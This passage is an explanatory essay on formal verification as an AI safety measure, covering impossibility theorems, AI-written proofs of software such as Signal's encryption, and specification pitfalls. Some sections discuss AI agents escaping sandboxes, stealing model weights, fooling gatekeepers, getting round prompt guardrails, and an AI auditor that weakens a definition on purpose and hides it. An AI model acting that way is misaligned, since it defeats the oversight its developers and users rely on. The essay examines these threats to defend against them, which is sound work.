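Omohundro agrees that current engineering practice wouldn't withstand such an adversary. He wants formal models that cover everything an attacker could do. His own example, the Rowhammer attack, shows how difficult this is. A program repeatedly accesses the same memory cells until nearby bits flip, which can reveal secret keys. A proof that assumes memory is perfect storage remains valid throughout the attack. Engineers can add the effect to their model only after someone discovers it.

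They also have to decide how detailed a model should be. Omohundro mentions the container ship that lost power in 2024 and destroyed Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge, killing six people. Proving that the ship keeps its power would be trivial in a circuit diagram where power sources never fail, and hopeless in a model of every atom. A useful proof needs a model between these two that lists the failures that could happen. Omohundro says the aim is to bound the probability of such failures and limit the damage they do. That is reasonable, but the bound would depend on data about real generators as well as on logic.

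### Biology has no complete set of rules

Dickson's objection is more serious when the proof has to cover living things or societies. He argues that proving a new virus harmless would require simulating years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single very simple cell with about two billion atoms, whereas a human body has around 36 trillion cells.

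The simulation would also need an accurate starting point. Scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the map took up 1.4 petabytes of data. Proving claims about society may be even harder. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context, so it isn't even clear what we would have to prove to show that a chatbot never misinforms anyone.

A proof doesn't always need a simulation or an exact starting point, however. Omohundro gives the example of a weight on a spring, whose total energy stays constant if there is no friction. If the energy is at most $E$ and the spring has stiffness $k$, the weight can never move further from its resting point than

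$$\sqrt{2E/k}$$

If the energy is at most 4 joules and the stiffness is 200 newtons per meter, the limit is 20 centimeters. This limit holds forever, and calculating it doesn't require knowing where the weight started. The chemical-tank calculation in the previous section similarly used a cautious range of pressures.

This reply works well for machines with known limits but poorly for a new virus, because biologists know of no comparable formula for how much harm a virus could do. A sufficiently cautious model would have to allow for the virus infecting everyone, so a gatekeeper using that model would block nearly every new sequence. Nobody can calculate what a virus will do to a person from the laws of physics, even if, as Omohundro also argues, physicists already know the laws that govern everyday matter.

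His better reply is to propose proving something narrower. He says that he and Tegmark mainly want to stop AI systems from exploiting software, hardware and institutions, and that they do not propose to start by deciding which DNA sequences are safe. This goal is more sensible, but it is a retreat from their 2023 scenario, in which a design program proves its designs safe for humans.

The narrower goal is easier because it usually concerns one system's defenses. To prove that a program resists attack, engineers need a model of that program and of what an attacker can send it. Proving that the program will never damage anything else would require a model of everything else, including, as one participant pointed out, undiscovered bugs in other people's database servers that a series of ordinary requests might trigger.

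The talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* raises a related objection to guaranteed safe AI, that a proof only shifts the problem to showing that the world model is accurate. The speaker would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. But people have to do that anyway before they can write a specification. A proof is worth the extra effort when there are too many possible cases to check by hand, as with the folder gate.

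Other participants replied that Dickson was attacking too strong a claim, because guaranteed safe AI can bound the probability of harm without proving that it is zero. He answered that a synthesizer with even a 1% chance of producing a bioweapon would not be very interesting. He is right if an attacker can keep trying, but a 1% bound could still be valuable if each failed attempt was likely to lead to an arrest.

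Two years of progress in AI have strengthened only the part of Omohundro's case that concerns proving theorems. In 2024 he cited experts who expected AI systems to prove theorems as well as people with PhDs by 2026, and the machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem suggests they were about right. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs. His doubts were mostly about models and specifications, and nobody can state "this virus is harmless" as precisely as mathematicians stated Fermat's theorem centuries ago.

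### Which DNA synthesizer could come with a proof?

Suppose a manufacturer wants a synthesizer that never builds anything on a list $L$ of dangerous sequences. Let $D(o)$ be the DNA that the machine builds when it receives order $o$. The specification is:

$$\forall o,\ \forall \ell \in L:\ D(o) \text{ does not contain } \ell$$

A program can check this by comparing letters, and engineers could prove that it does so correctly for every possible order. Much of the work would resemble the proof about the folder gate.

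But an exact match is too narrow. A virus with 30,000 letters has 90,000 variants that differ from it by one substituted letter, and about four billion that differ by two. The machine could block all of these by measuring how similar an order is to each sequence on the list, though somebody would have to choose the cutoff. One that is too broad would stop vaccine researchers from making harmless relatives of the virus, and one that is too narrow would let dangerous variants through. Either way, a new pathogen that resembles nothing on the list would get through.

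People actually want a machine that never builds anything harmful, but nobody can yet specify that. A test for harm would have to predict what a sequence's product does inside a body, how it spreads, and what people might do with it. Dickson's objections apply fully to this machine but hardly at all to the one with a list.

Omohundro suggests another design, in which the machine builds only sequences that a regulator or review committee has signed with a cryptographic key. The proof would show that the machine builds nothing without a valid signature, so the machine wouldn't have to detect harmful sequences. The regulator or committee would do that instead, but it could make mistakes, and researchers would have to wait for approval. The signatures would also depend on the assumption that certain mathematical problems are hard to solve. Omohundro acknowledges that nobody has proved this kind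 of assumption, and that some older ones fail against quantum computers.

With either design, someone still has to confirm that the proof describes the machine in the laboratory. Dickson points out that an inspector might have to take the machine apart to do this, and that a person who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect anything. Omohundro proposes trustworthy records of how each component was made, along with sensors that erase the machine's keys if someone tampers with it. These would make an honestly built machine harder to alter, but they wouldn't show that the manufacturer was honest or that the sensors detect every kind of tampering. Dickson is therefore probably right that such guarantees need regular physical inspections. Inspections cost money and can expose trade secrets, but needing them doesn't make the proof worthless.

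Engineers could realistically build a synthesizer that refuses listed sequences, but one that refuses every harmful sequence would first need advances in biology. The first machine could prevent some attacks, but that doesn't show that proofs could stop bioterrorism at every stage.

### Why no checker can judge every program

Another kind of objection comes from mathematics. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can always work out whether other programs will eventually stop. Suppose a program H could always answer this correctly.

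1. Write a program G that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop if it were given its own text as input.
2. If H's answer is "it stops", G runs forever. If the answer is "it never stops", G stops at once.
3. Now give G its own text. If H's answer is "it stops", G runs forever. If the answer is "it never stops", G stops.

H is wrong about G in both cases, so H can't exist.

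A perfect safety checker is also impossible. For any program M, we can build a new program that first runs M without any visible effect and then, if M stops, writes outside its folder. The new program is unsafe exactly when M stops. A checker that correctly sorted every program into safe and unsafe could therefore determine whether any given program stops, which no program can do.

Rice's theorem extends this to every property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others lack. Suppose a program that runs forever and does nothing visible has the property, and let Q be a program that lacks it. We can then build a program that runs M silently and, if M stops, behaves like Q. This new program lacks the property exactly when M stops, so a perfect checker for the property would again solve the halting problem. If the program that runs forever lacks the property, the same argument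 works with a Q that has it.

The theorem concerns what programs do, not facts about their text, such as whether a program contains an instruction to delete files. It also assumes that programs can use unlimited time and memory, and that the checker must always finish and be right about every program.

Alfonseca and colleagues used this kind of construction in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. CSER, a research center at Cambridge that studies existential risk, published *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'*, which objects to popular accounts of that paper. Many of them treated it as a proof that nobody can design a complex AI system without unintended consequences. That conclusion doesn't follow from the halting problem, and if it did, much of formal verification would be pointless too. The theorem rules out a method that works for every program, but WaVe's developers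 needed a proof about only one.

### Recent impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys many such theorems and concludes that some rule out 100% guarantees of security. It also finds that some are too specific, or depend on hidden assumptions that limit their use. The newer results have the same problem, so it matters exactly what each one proves.

Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that reads programs written by an AI system. He assumes that the programs can express any computation and have no time limit. The gatekeeper has finite rules, judges programs by their visible behavior, and must support each verdict with evidence that a machine can check in a finite time. He shows that some kinds of verdict can't cover every program they should:

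| Rule for the program | Could evidence identify every violation? | Could evidence identify every compliant program? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Never let the output depend on a secret | No | No |
| Always answer eventually | No | No |

Proving that a program will never take a forbidden action can be much harder than confirming that it does take one, which only requires running the program until the action happens. For example, a program could check the even numbers above 2 in order and open a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The safe stays shut forever only if Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem, is true. Mathematicians have found no exception up to $4 \times 10^{18}$, so the program would pass an ordinary test, but nobody can yet prove that it will never open the safe.

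Some safe programs cannot be certified under a given set of reliable rules, even if mathematicians solve every famous problem. Pérez-Acle builds a program that searches for evidence, valid under the gatekeeper's own rules, that the program itself is safe. If it finds any, it opens the safe, an unsafe act. The evidence would then support a false claim, which reliable rules never allow. The search therefore never succeeds, so the program is safe but the gatekeeper can never certify it.

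This example also shows a mistake in Omohundro's argument that, by Gödel's completeness theorem, any safety property that holds has a formal proof. The theorem guarantees a proof only for statements that are true in every mathematical structure that fits the axioms. The safety of Pérez-Acle's program can be true without meeting that condition, so the lack of a proof doesn't always mean there is a weakness for an attacker to find.

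A time limit makes the problem solvable in principle, since the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation until time is up. But no checker that is always right can be much faster than this on every program, because a program could run the checker on itself and, if the verdict came early enough, do the opposite of what the checker predicted.

Difficult cases seem to be rare among programs not designed to be difficult. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. He left out programs whose status he couldn't determine. Among the rest, running each program for 128 steps exposed all the unsafe ones. But an AI system trying to get past a gatekeeper wouldn't choose programs at random. He also overstates the theorem when he writes that watching a safe program can never clear it for good. The theorem shows only that no rulebook can clear every safe program. We can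 tell that a program is safe if it stops without opening the safe, or if it has no instruction to open it.

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, starts from a different idea. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string $x$, written $K(x)$, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A million zeros have low complexity, while a million random digits almost certainly have high complexity. Here $x$ is a record of an AI system's input, its output and the policy it should follow. Let $P(x)$ mean that the output complies with the policy. Hasan assumes that the verifier proves only true statements, that a program can list all its proofs, and that compliant records are common enough for some to be very complex. He then shows that for every sufficiently large $n$, the verifier can't prove any statement of the form:

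$$P(x) \land K(x) > n$$

Suppose it could. A short program could go through all the proofs, find the first one of this form and print the $x$ it mentions. The program would consist of a fixed part plus about $\log_2 n$ bits to store $n$. If the fixed part took 10,000 bits and $n$ were a million, the whole program would be about 10,020 bits long. Yet it would print a string that supposedly no program of a million bits or less can print, which is a contradiction.

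Hasan concludes that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant records above any given complexity. This doesn't follow, because a verifier can prove that a record complies without proving anything about its complexity. Suppose the policy is that a vehicle's chosen speed must stay below 50. The camera image in the record can be arbitrarily complex, but a program only has to read one number to check the speed. Hasan suggests attaching a proof to each record as a remedy, but if the verifier's logic contained no proof for some record, there would be no proof to attach.

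The theorem that has attracted the most official attention comes from *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025), by Apostol Vassilev of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Vassilev considers a finite set of guardrails meant to block harmful prompts to an AI system. He assumes that the guardrails are computable and that there are infinitely many harmful prompts, since anyone can lengthen a harmful prompt by adding harmless text. He proves that no checker can verify every true statement about such prompts.

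The proof shows that the checker can't confirm that the prompt is complex, meaning that every program that prints it is longer than a certain length. The checker may still recognize the prompt as harmful and block it. In a June 2026 announcement, NIST presented the result as proof of a broader claim, that there will always be a way to make an AI system disregard its rules. A filter that blocks every prompt is a simple counterexample to that claim, because no harmful prompt can get past it. So is a filter that accepts only ten approved questions, if those questions are harmless.

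Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to some maximum length. One branch of that proof covers a case in which the statement about complexity is false, and a checker's failure to verify a false statement is hardly a limitation. The length limit also makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a perfect filter exists mathematically as a complete list of the prompts to block, although the list would be far too large to build.

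Still, people have repeatedly found ways around real guardrails, and human language gives attackers a huge number of ways to disguise a request. NIST advises continuing to search for new attacks, updating the guardrails and limiting the damage when an attack succeeds. This is good advice, but experience with attacks supports it more than the theorem does.

### A checker can refuse what it can't prove

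The standard reply to Rice's theorem is that a checker doesn't have to recognize every safe program. It can accept the ones it manages to prove safe and reject everything else, including some safe programs. Let $S$ be the set of all safe programs, $U$ the programs people need and $A$ the programs the gatekeeper accepts. It does its job if:

$$U \subseteq A \subseteq S$$

Rice's theorem rules out a checker that always finishes and whose set of accepted programs, $A$, equals the set of safe programs, $S$. It allows a smaller $A$, which could still include every program people need and no unsafe ones. Linux, for example, has a verifier for small programs that run inside the core of the operating system. It admits those it can prove safe and rejects the rest. Pérez-Acle gives this as an example of what his theorem still allows.

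Such checks are less useful because they reject some safe machines, and how many they reject depends on the method. Pérez-Acle measured this for a very crude rule that rejects any machine containing the forbidden action, even if the machine could never reach it. The rule accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three internal states and 47.3% of those with five. A better checker could accept many more, because machines this small can be analyzed completely.

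Proving that deliberately written software is correct may take only modest extra effort. Omohundro argues that a competent programmer already has a reason to think the code is correct, and that an AI system could turn this reason into a formal proof. He cites estimates that a formal proof is about four to ten times as long as the informal version. Engineers can also choose designs that are easy to verify, which avoids the strange programs used in the impossibility theorems.

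Nobody can give even an informal argument that a large language model will always behave safely. Tegmark and Omohundro accept this, and expect that powerful systems deployed with proofs will generally not be neural networks. Instead, they expect AI to discover useful methods and rewrite them as ordinary code that comes with a proof. It is unclear whether ordinary code could do most of what language models do. If it can't, a gatekeeper that required a proof of the whole AI system would reject the most useful systems, and developers would have a strong reason to avoid the gatekeeper.

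A gatekeeper that checks individual actions avoids this problem because the AI system behind it doesn't need to be verified. A DNA synthesizer can stop when it has no proof, but a power grid needs a trusted backup, as do the aircraft and the chemical tank.

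## How much software can AI now prove correct?

Omohundro expected AI systems to write the formal proofs that programmers rarely have time for, and by late 2026 they were doing so on a large scale. AI systems have proved that parts of 123 open-source libraries (collections of reusable code) won't crash under stated conditions. They have also proved that the core of Signal's encryption protects messages if certain cryptographic assumptions hold. Nobody has proved a whole phone or hospital network secure. Deciding what to prove is now harder than writing the proofs, which used to be the main obstacle.

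### Why the author of a proof doesn't have to be reliable

Language models can be used to write proofs about security-critical code, even though their confident mistakes are usually a good reason to keep them away from it. The proof checker rejects a wrong proof whoever wrote it, and the model can try again, perhaps thousands of times. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* reports that, for this reason, Anthropic's model Claude could work on proofs with little human involvement.

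The checker also helps with training. As Metz describes, an AI system can learn to write better Lean code by trial and error, without needing people to grade each attempt.

Experts spent about 20 years of work proving the seL4 kernel correct and six on the CompCert compiler, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol*. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* describes an early stage in automating this work, when Claude could complete many difficult steps alone but needed a human "project manager". *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) reports that a 7,800-line proof about a compiler took about 96 hours with AI, while a comparable proof by hand had taken months.

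Computer-checked proofs in mathematics have become far longer. In 2005, a proof of the four-color theorem in Rocq, an older proof checker similar to Lean, was a landmark, with about 60,000 lines. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem ran to 13 million lines, and Anthropic says Claude wrote it in 11 days. In November 2026, an Anthropic researcher released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. Hindustan Times reported that it was roughly 17 million lines long, and the organization that develops Lean confirmed a day later that Lean accepted it.

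These results don't transfer directly to software, because nobody can state what a web browser should do as precisely as they can state Fermat's theorem. Metz adds that training AI to verify code is significantly harder, because software is much messier than mathematics.

### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

Fuzzing tools test a program by sending it huge numbers of generated inputs and watching for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries. For each library, developers write short fuzz tests that take a string of bytes and pass it to some part of the code, called an entry point.

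Anthropic worked with the verification firm Theorem to replace this sampling with proof. The results appear in Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). Claude first turned existing fuzz tests into formal specifications. For a test that compiles to the program $P$, the specification looks roughly like this:

$$\forall b:\ \mathrm{size}(b) < 64\ \text{MB} \ \Rightarrow\ P \text{ exits normally on input } b$$

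Here $b$ is any string of bytes. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that a normal exit rules out crashes, memory errors and failed assertions (checks that developers put in the code). The number of possible inputs is more than 150 million digits long, so no fuzzer could try them all.

Claude then wrote proofs for 239 entry points, and Rocq checked them. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length in its title, though published accounts disagree about the figure. At 180 million lines, the average would be about 750,000 lines per entry point.

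Trying to prove that code is safe can also expose a bug. Suppose a decompression program keeps a counter of how many bytes are free in its output area. Each time it writes, it subtracts the number of bytes written from the counter. To prove that the program never writes outside the area, Claude has to show that each write is no larger than the space left. If the code doesn't guarantee this, Claude can't complete that step of the proof.

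Many counters can't hold negative numbers, so subtracting 5 from a 32-bit counter that holds 3 makes it wrap around to 4,294,967,294. The program then acts as if it had four gigabytes of space and overwrites other data in memory. Attackers often look for these errors.

РБК-Украина reports that Claude found hundreds of hidden bugs. One was a counter that could drop below zero during decompression and cause an out-of-bounds write. Another, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 MB of input and more than 2 GB of memory. Fuzzers could easily miss this one because they usually run short inputs so they can try more of them. Claude also found an out-of-bounds read that depended on the order of operations on open files, and a vulnerability in libexpat, a popular library for reading XML files.

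Claude fixed bugs and wrote new proofs for the corrected programs. Those proofs help only people who run the corrected versions, so the benefit depends on maintainers accepting the fixes and users installing them.

"Doesn't crash" was a good property for a study of this size because it means much the same for an image decoder as for an XML parser, so nobody had to write a full account of what each library should do. But the proofs don't establish that the software gives correct results. A decoder can show the wrong picture without crashing, and a login check can accept every password. A proof about one entry point also doesn't cover code that its fuzz test never reaches.

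The proofs cover programs compiled for RISC-V, a family of processors that few phones or servers use. The same library compiled for another processor is a different program, so the guarantee doesn't automatically apply to it. The bugs are more likely to appear in both versions, because most of them probably come from the shared source code. The proofs also cover only single-threaded programs, but server software often runs several threads at once, and some of the hardest bugs arise when threads interfere with each other.

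*Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof about a whole Linux process running a program on an x86 processor. Zellic, a security company, and its partner V12 published the proof and believe it is the first of its kind. Most servers use x86 processors, whose instruction set is harder to describe mathematically than RISC-V. Like Anthropic's proofs, this one covers a statically linked program, which contains all its library code.

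### Signal's encryption

On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind presented AlphaProof Code, a system of AI agents that proves properties of software. DeepMind applied it to libsignal, the Signal messaging app's encryption library. ETV Bharat's *AlphaProof Code* (2026) notes that WhatsApp and Google Messages use the same encryption protocol.

DeepMind needed a much more detailed specification for Signal than "doesn't crash", because the protocol is meant to limit the damage even after someone steals a key. A simplified version shows how. Suppose a phone uses the key $k_n$ for message $n$ and then computes the next key as:

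$$k_{n+1} = H(k_n)$$

The function $H$ is easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse. A thief who steals $k_5$ can compute $k_6$ and every later key, but can't work back to $k_4$. Earlier messages therefore stay secret if the phone has deleted the old keys. To protect later messages too, the two phones regularly agree on a fresh secret $s$ and mix it in:

$$k_{n+1} = H(k_n, s)$$

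Changing keys soon makes a stolen key useless if the thief has lost access to the phone and so doesn't know $s$, but it doesn't help if the thief still has access and can read $s$ too.

Libnanews' *Signal* explains that DeepMind's proofs cover the Signal protocol's initial key exchange, called PQXDH, and its Triple Ratchet, which changes the keys during a conversation. Both include protection against future quantum computers. DeepMind proved confidentiality and authentication properties, and protection after certain compromises.

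The proof has two main parts. About 1.2 million lines of Lean show that the specified protocol has the security properties. Another 5.3 million show that the compiled program follows the specification, instruction by instruction, on the Arm processors common in phones. Researchers have often proved facts about protocol designs, but programmers can implement a secure design badly. Joining the two parts gives a theorem about the compiled program.

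These 6.5 million lines of proof depend on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust, which contain the specifications and a description of how the machine works. The trusted lines are only 0.4% of the proof's length, but there are about 19 times as many as in WaVe, the verified gate for running untrusted programs, so a careful audit would take far longer than an afternoon or two.

According to ETV Bharat, human experts reviewed every specification. AI agents then audited the work and flagged about 1% of the codebase for people to examine again. The flagging saves time, but the experts' review is the more important protection, because an AI system that had weakened a definition, by accident or on purpose, could also fail to flag it.

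DeepMind tested the process by putting two previously fixed bugs back into an isolated copy of the code. In both cases the agents produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is more informative than failing to prove the code secure, which could happen because the agents weren't capable enough. But two known bugs are a small sample, and they provide little evidence about attacks that nobody considered when writing the specification.

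The work took four weeks, and DeepMind's researchers say that such tasks have historically taken expert teams years. The comparison somewhat overstates the AI system's advantage. UA.News' *Google DeepMind formally verifies part of Signal protocol* reports that the Signal Foundation's earlier verification work sped up the analysis, and that DeepMind did not disclose the cost, which could be high because many agents ran in parallel for four weeks. Still, the head start could not plausibly have cut years of work to weeks without a large contribution from AI.

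DeepMind found no new vulnerabilities in the parts of Signal's code that it verified. The code had already received unusual scrutiny, so this result isn't surprising, and it doesn't conflict with Claude finding hundreds of bugs elsewhere.

The proof assumes that the basic cryptographic components work correctly. For each one, DeepMind used a contract, a statement of what the component is supposed to do. In the simplified example, the proof would assume that nobody can reverse $H$. An error in one of these components could expose messages even though the theorem would still be true. The first exchange also relies on an older cryptographic assumption for authentication, so it protects secrecy against quantum computers better than it protects authentication.

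The theorem also doesn't cover the rest of the phone. As Tom's Hardware points out, the proof probably wouldn't catch code added to the app to copy messages. Someone who steals an unlocked phone can read the screen.

### A theorem that holds for every program

DeepMind's researchers reported that "the majority of our effort went not into proofs but into specifications". Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, describe the same shift. They work for a verification company, so they have a commercial interest in saying that people are still needed, but there is good evidence for their claim. A small Lean program shows the problem:

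```lean
def withdraw (balance amount : Int) : Int := -1000000

theorem never_overdrawn (balance amount : Int)
    (h1 : 0 < amount)
    (h2 : amount ≤ balance)
    (h3 : balance ≤ 0) :
    0 ≤ withdraw balance amount := by
  omega
```

The function is meant to return a customer's new balance after a withdrawal, but it always returns a debt of one million. Lean still accepts the theorem that the new balance is never negative.

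The mistake is in the line `h3`, which has "balance ≤ 0" instead of "balance ≥ 0". The three conditions now require an amount above zero, a balance at least as large as the amount, and a balance of zero or less. No two numbers meet all three conditions, so the theorem is true whatever the program does. Logicians call such a statement vacuous. The command `omega`, which handles arithmetic, finds the contradiction without using the program.

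With the typo corrected, the theorem is no longer vacuous, and Lean would reject any proof of it for this program. But the theorem is still too weak, because Lean would accept a proof of it for a program that returns zero for every withdrawal and so wipes out the customer's savings. To rule this out, the specification has to require that the new balance equal the old balance minus the amount withdrawn.

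People can find these mistakes by reading a theorem of a few lines, but in 26,000 lines they could miss a contradiction between two definitions hundreds of pages apart.

### Testing a specification

Turning what people want into a formal specification is called intent formalization. No proof can show that someone has done it correctly, because what people want exists only in their heads or in ordinary language. But several methods can find mistakes.

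One check is to prove that a theorem's conditions can all hold at once. For the corrected bank theorem, a balance of 100 and a withdrawal of 30 meet all three conditions. For the version with the typo, no values meet the conditions, and a search for them would soon expose the problem.

Another check is to try the specification on known answers. The right result for that withdrawal is 70. A good specification should accept 70 and reject everything else, but the corrected theorem also accepts zero, so it needs strengthening. Developers can also break the program on purpose, such as by replacing the minus sign with a plus. If the proof still succeeds, the specification can't detect that error. DeepMind's two restored bugs were a test of this kind that used real mistakes.

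Sometimes an existing program can serve as the specification. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a tool that takes Rocq code and generates a theorem that any correct translation into Lean must satisfy. Nobody has to write a specification for each program, so the method can scale to larger amounts of code. But if the original program has a bug, a faithful translation will have it too.

Human review remains necessary for anything that has no reliable original. Succinct's staff placed each theorem from a research paper beside its Lean version and found that this made review significantly easier. The work also revealed an error in the paper's 30 pages of dense mathematics, which claimed that one protocol leaks no information when it could leak a negligible amount. The staff still found it harder to write the trusted definitions than to produce the proofs.

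Leaving every step to AI weakens these safeguards. In one experiment, an AI agent received the requirements for a program that runs the 47 basic RISC-V instructions. Within 30 minutes it had written 1,859 lines of Rocq, including specifications and proofs, and converted the result to C++. The program passed all 265 tests, but a language model had also written the tests. If a model misunderstands a requirement, the same misunderstanding could appear in the program, the specification and the tests, in which case neither the proofs nor the tests would expose it.

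### How well AI systems work out what code should do

The most familiar benchmarks for AI provers supply the statements to be proved, which makes them easier than a task where the prover must also choose what to prove. Logical Intelligence, a startup that also works on software, reports that its prover solved 99.4% of PutnamBench, a set of precisely stated problems from a university mathematics competition. *VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test closer to real software, with 849 proof tasks from eight systems written in the programming language Rust. But people had already verified those systems, so they had already decided what to prove. A high score on either benchmark therefore doesn't show whether an AI system can choose a good statement to prove.

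Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) offers a more direct measurement. A logic bug violates the rules a particular program should follow, often without causing a crash. The researchers collected 21 such bugs from four open-source projects, gave Claude Mythos 5 the uncorrected code, and asked it to find inputs that would expose them. An input counted if the corrected and uncorrected versions gave different results for it. In half the trials, they also told the model which rule the code should obey.

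Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) gives the results for the four methods:

| Method | Bugs found with the rule supplied | Bugs found without it |
|---|---|---|
| Informal correctness proofs | 21 | 8 |
| Code review by an AI agent | 20 | 11 |
| Symbolic execution, which analyzes many possible runs at once | 2 | 0 |
| Fuzzing with AI help | 1 | 0 |

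The informal proofs were arguments in ordinary language, and no checker verified them. The model still found every bug when it knew the rule, but it missed 13 of 21 when it didn't. Most of the difficulty was in working out what the code was supposed to do. The sample is small, and the researchers assumed that a successful input came from correct reasoning.

AI systems are also getting better at this part. In the code-review test without the rule, Claude Sonnet 4.5 found one bug, Claude Opus 4.5 found five and Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Memory explains some of the gain, because newer models could recall most of the older bugs from their training data. Among the nine bugs that no model recalled, Sonnet 4.5 found none, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five. Since Mythos 5.2 inferred the right rule for only about half of these bugs, it can't yet write specifications for critical software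 without supervision.

### Compilers, machine models and checkers

Even with a perfect specification, a proof can give false confidence if another part of the trusted base is wrong. In the same project, Anthropic's researchers found a previously unknown flaw in the Rust compiler. A faulty compiler can turn source code that has been proved correct into an incorrect program. They also found a flaw in the Linux verifier, which Pérez-Acle had cited as a checker that rejects whatever it can't prove safe. A bug in such a checker's own code can cause it to accept unsafe programs despite that policy.

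Proofs about compiled programs don't require trusting a compiler, which is why the projects on open-source libraries, Signal and x86 all worked with compiled programs. Leip adds that one description of a processor works for programs in many languages. But somebody has to write that description. The Ethereum Foundation lists what a similar proof still assumes is correct, including the official mathematical description of RISC-V and the tools that convert it into Lean. For Signal, AI agents wrote the first definitions of the Arm instructions. Engineers can test such definitions by running the same instructions on a real chip, although they can't try every combination.

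A different model gap arises when a team proves something about a simplified design. Category Labs, which develops software for the Monad blockchain, wanted to prove that accounts can always pay their fees. Its engineers started from a written proposal, before the software existed, and found the first bug in the design within a few weeks. At that point their theorem covered only a mathematical model of the checks. They later proved that the real C++ function was equivalent to the model, which closed this part of the gap.

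Trying to prove software correct can be useful even if nobody completes the proof, because the attempt can uncover bugs. Tolmach and Klaus recount how Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic, asked Claude Opus 5.5 to formalize one of the company's software packages. A couple of short prompts led to 16 sets of corrections. Tolmach and Klaus accept that the bugs were real but deny that such a run shows the remaining code is correct, since no one has checked whether the model's specification matches what the developers need.

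As such projects multiply, Keles's objection to the phrase "formally verified software" matters more in practice. ETV Bharat credited AI in a headline with proving that Signal's and WhatsApp's encryption works. DeepMind had proved stated properties of one library, compiled for one kind of processor, on the assumption that the basic cryptography is sound, and had not examined WhatsApp's app.

Security companies already disagree about what it means to call code "verified". Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) reports five new vulnerabilities in cryptographic libraries from Cryspen, a company known for verified code. Cryspen replied with an essay about the strengths and limits of formal verification. Symbolic Software is a party to the dispute, so its account of Cryspen's conduct calls for some caution.

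## Which catastrophic risks could verified software and hardware reduce?

Verified software and hardware could reduce the risks that depend on an attacker exploiting a flaw in a computer system. Verification can make it harder to take over a power grid's computers, copy an AI model from a data center or disable a chip used to enforce a treaty. It does little against an attacker who logs in with a stolen password, because a system that accepts a correct password is working as specified.

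| Route | Components in the way | Property that matters | What a perfect proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on infrastructure | Remote-access gateways, network libraries, controllers | No outside message can run the attacker's code | Stolen passwords, harmful but valid commands |
| Theft of model weights | Encryption, hypervisors, network limits | Only a set amount of data can leave | Insiders, copies kept elsewhere |
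| AI agent leaves its environment | Sandboxes, network rules, access controls | The agent reaches only approved systems | Bad approvals, persuasion, harm inside approved systems |
| Tampering with hardware limits | Processors, boot code, roots of trust | The chip runs only signed firmware and reports it truthfully | Stolen signing keys, physical attacks, undeclared chips |

### Why security experts want more verification

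*AI Security Priorities*, an agenda led by the security company Irregular and the research organization RAND, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. Its case for verification starts from the concern that AI agents may become too numerous and fast for people to watch most of what they do, and that some may look for flaws in the systems that contain them.

Having one AI agent approve another's actions is a weak safeguard because agents trained on similar data tend to make the same mistakes. As with the two protection systems at Sizewell B, multiplying their failure rates would underestimate the chance that both fail. Proving that an access control meets its specification avoids this problem, at least if people have checked the specification, and rules out a whole class of flaws.

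The ranking is fragile because a few high scores can dominate a project's average. Fourteen experts attended a workshop and scored projects from 1 to 5. The researchers converted these scores to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. Verification averaged 35.20, which ten experts would produce if three gave it a 5, five gave it a 4 and two gave it a 3. With those scores, changing one 5 to a 4 would have lowered the average to 26.2 and dropped verification out of the top ten.

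The experts also scored a narrower idea than the published priority. They rated proofs that prevent specific actions by an unaligned AI, such as copying itself out of its developer's systems. Specialist authors then wrote the detailed proposals, which include verified compilers, network equipment and audit logs. We can therefore infer little from the score about how the experts would rate verified software for a water plant.

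Verification did badly on cost-effectiveness, which the researchers calculated as:

$$\frac{\text{average importance}}{\text{average effort} \times (\text{existing efforts} + 1)}$$

It scored 0.03, while an online library of security resources scored 2.29 with an importance of only 8.75. The formula divides credit equally among all projects with the same goal, so a new project in a crowded field scores poorly even if it would add something different. Seven experts estimated the effort before AI systems wrote the large software proofs of late 2026. They might give a lower estimate today, but the number of existing projects has also grown.

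The researchers acknowledge that they recruited experts largely through professional networks and that the small groups make the scores sensitive to individual judgments. They also disclose that one of them co-founded a company that sells tools for monitoring AI agents and could benefit from the verification recommendation. RAND had independent reviewers check for this kind of bias.

### Attacks on critical infrastructure

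To black out a region over the internet, an attacker has to reach the computers that control the equipment, which means getting past remote-access gateways, network libraries and programs that interpret incoming messages. It is useful to prove that no message, however malformed, can crash this software or make it run the attacker's code.

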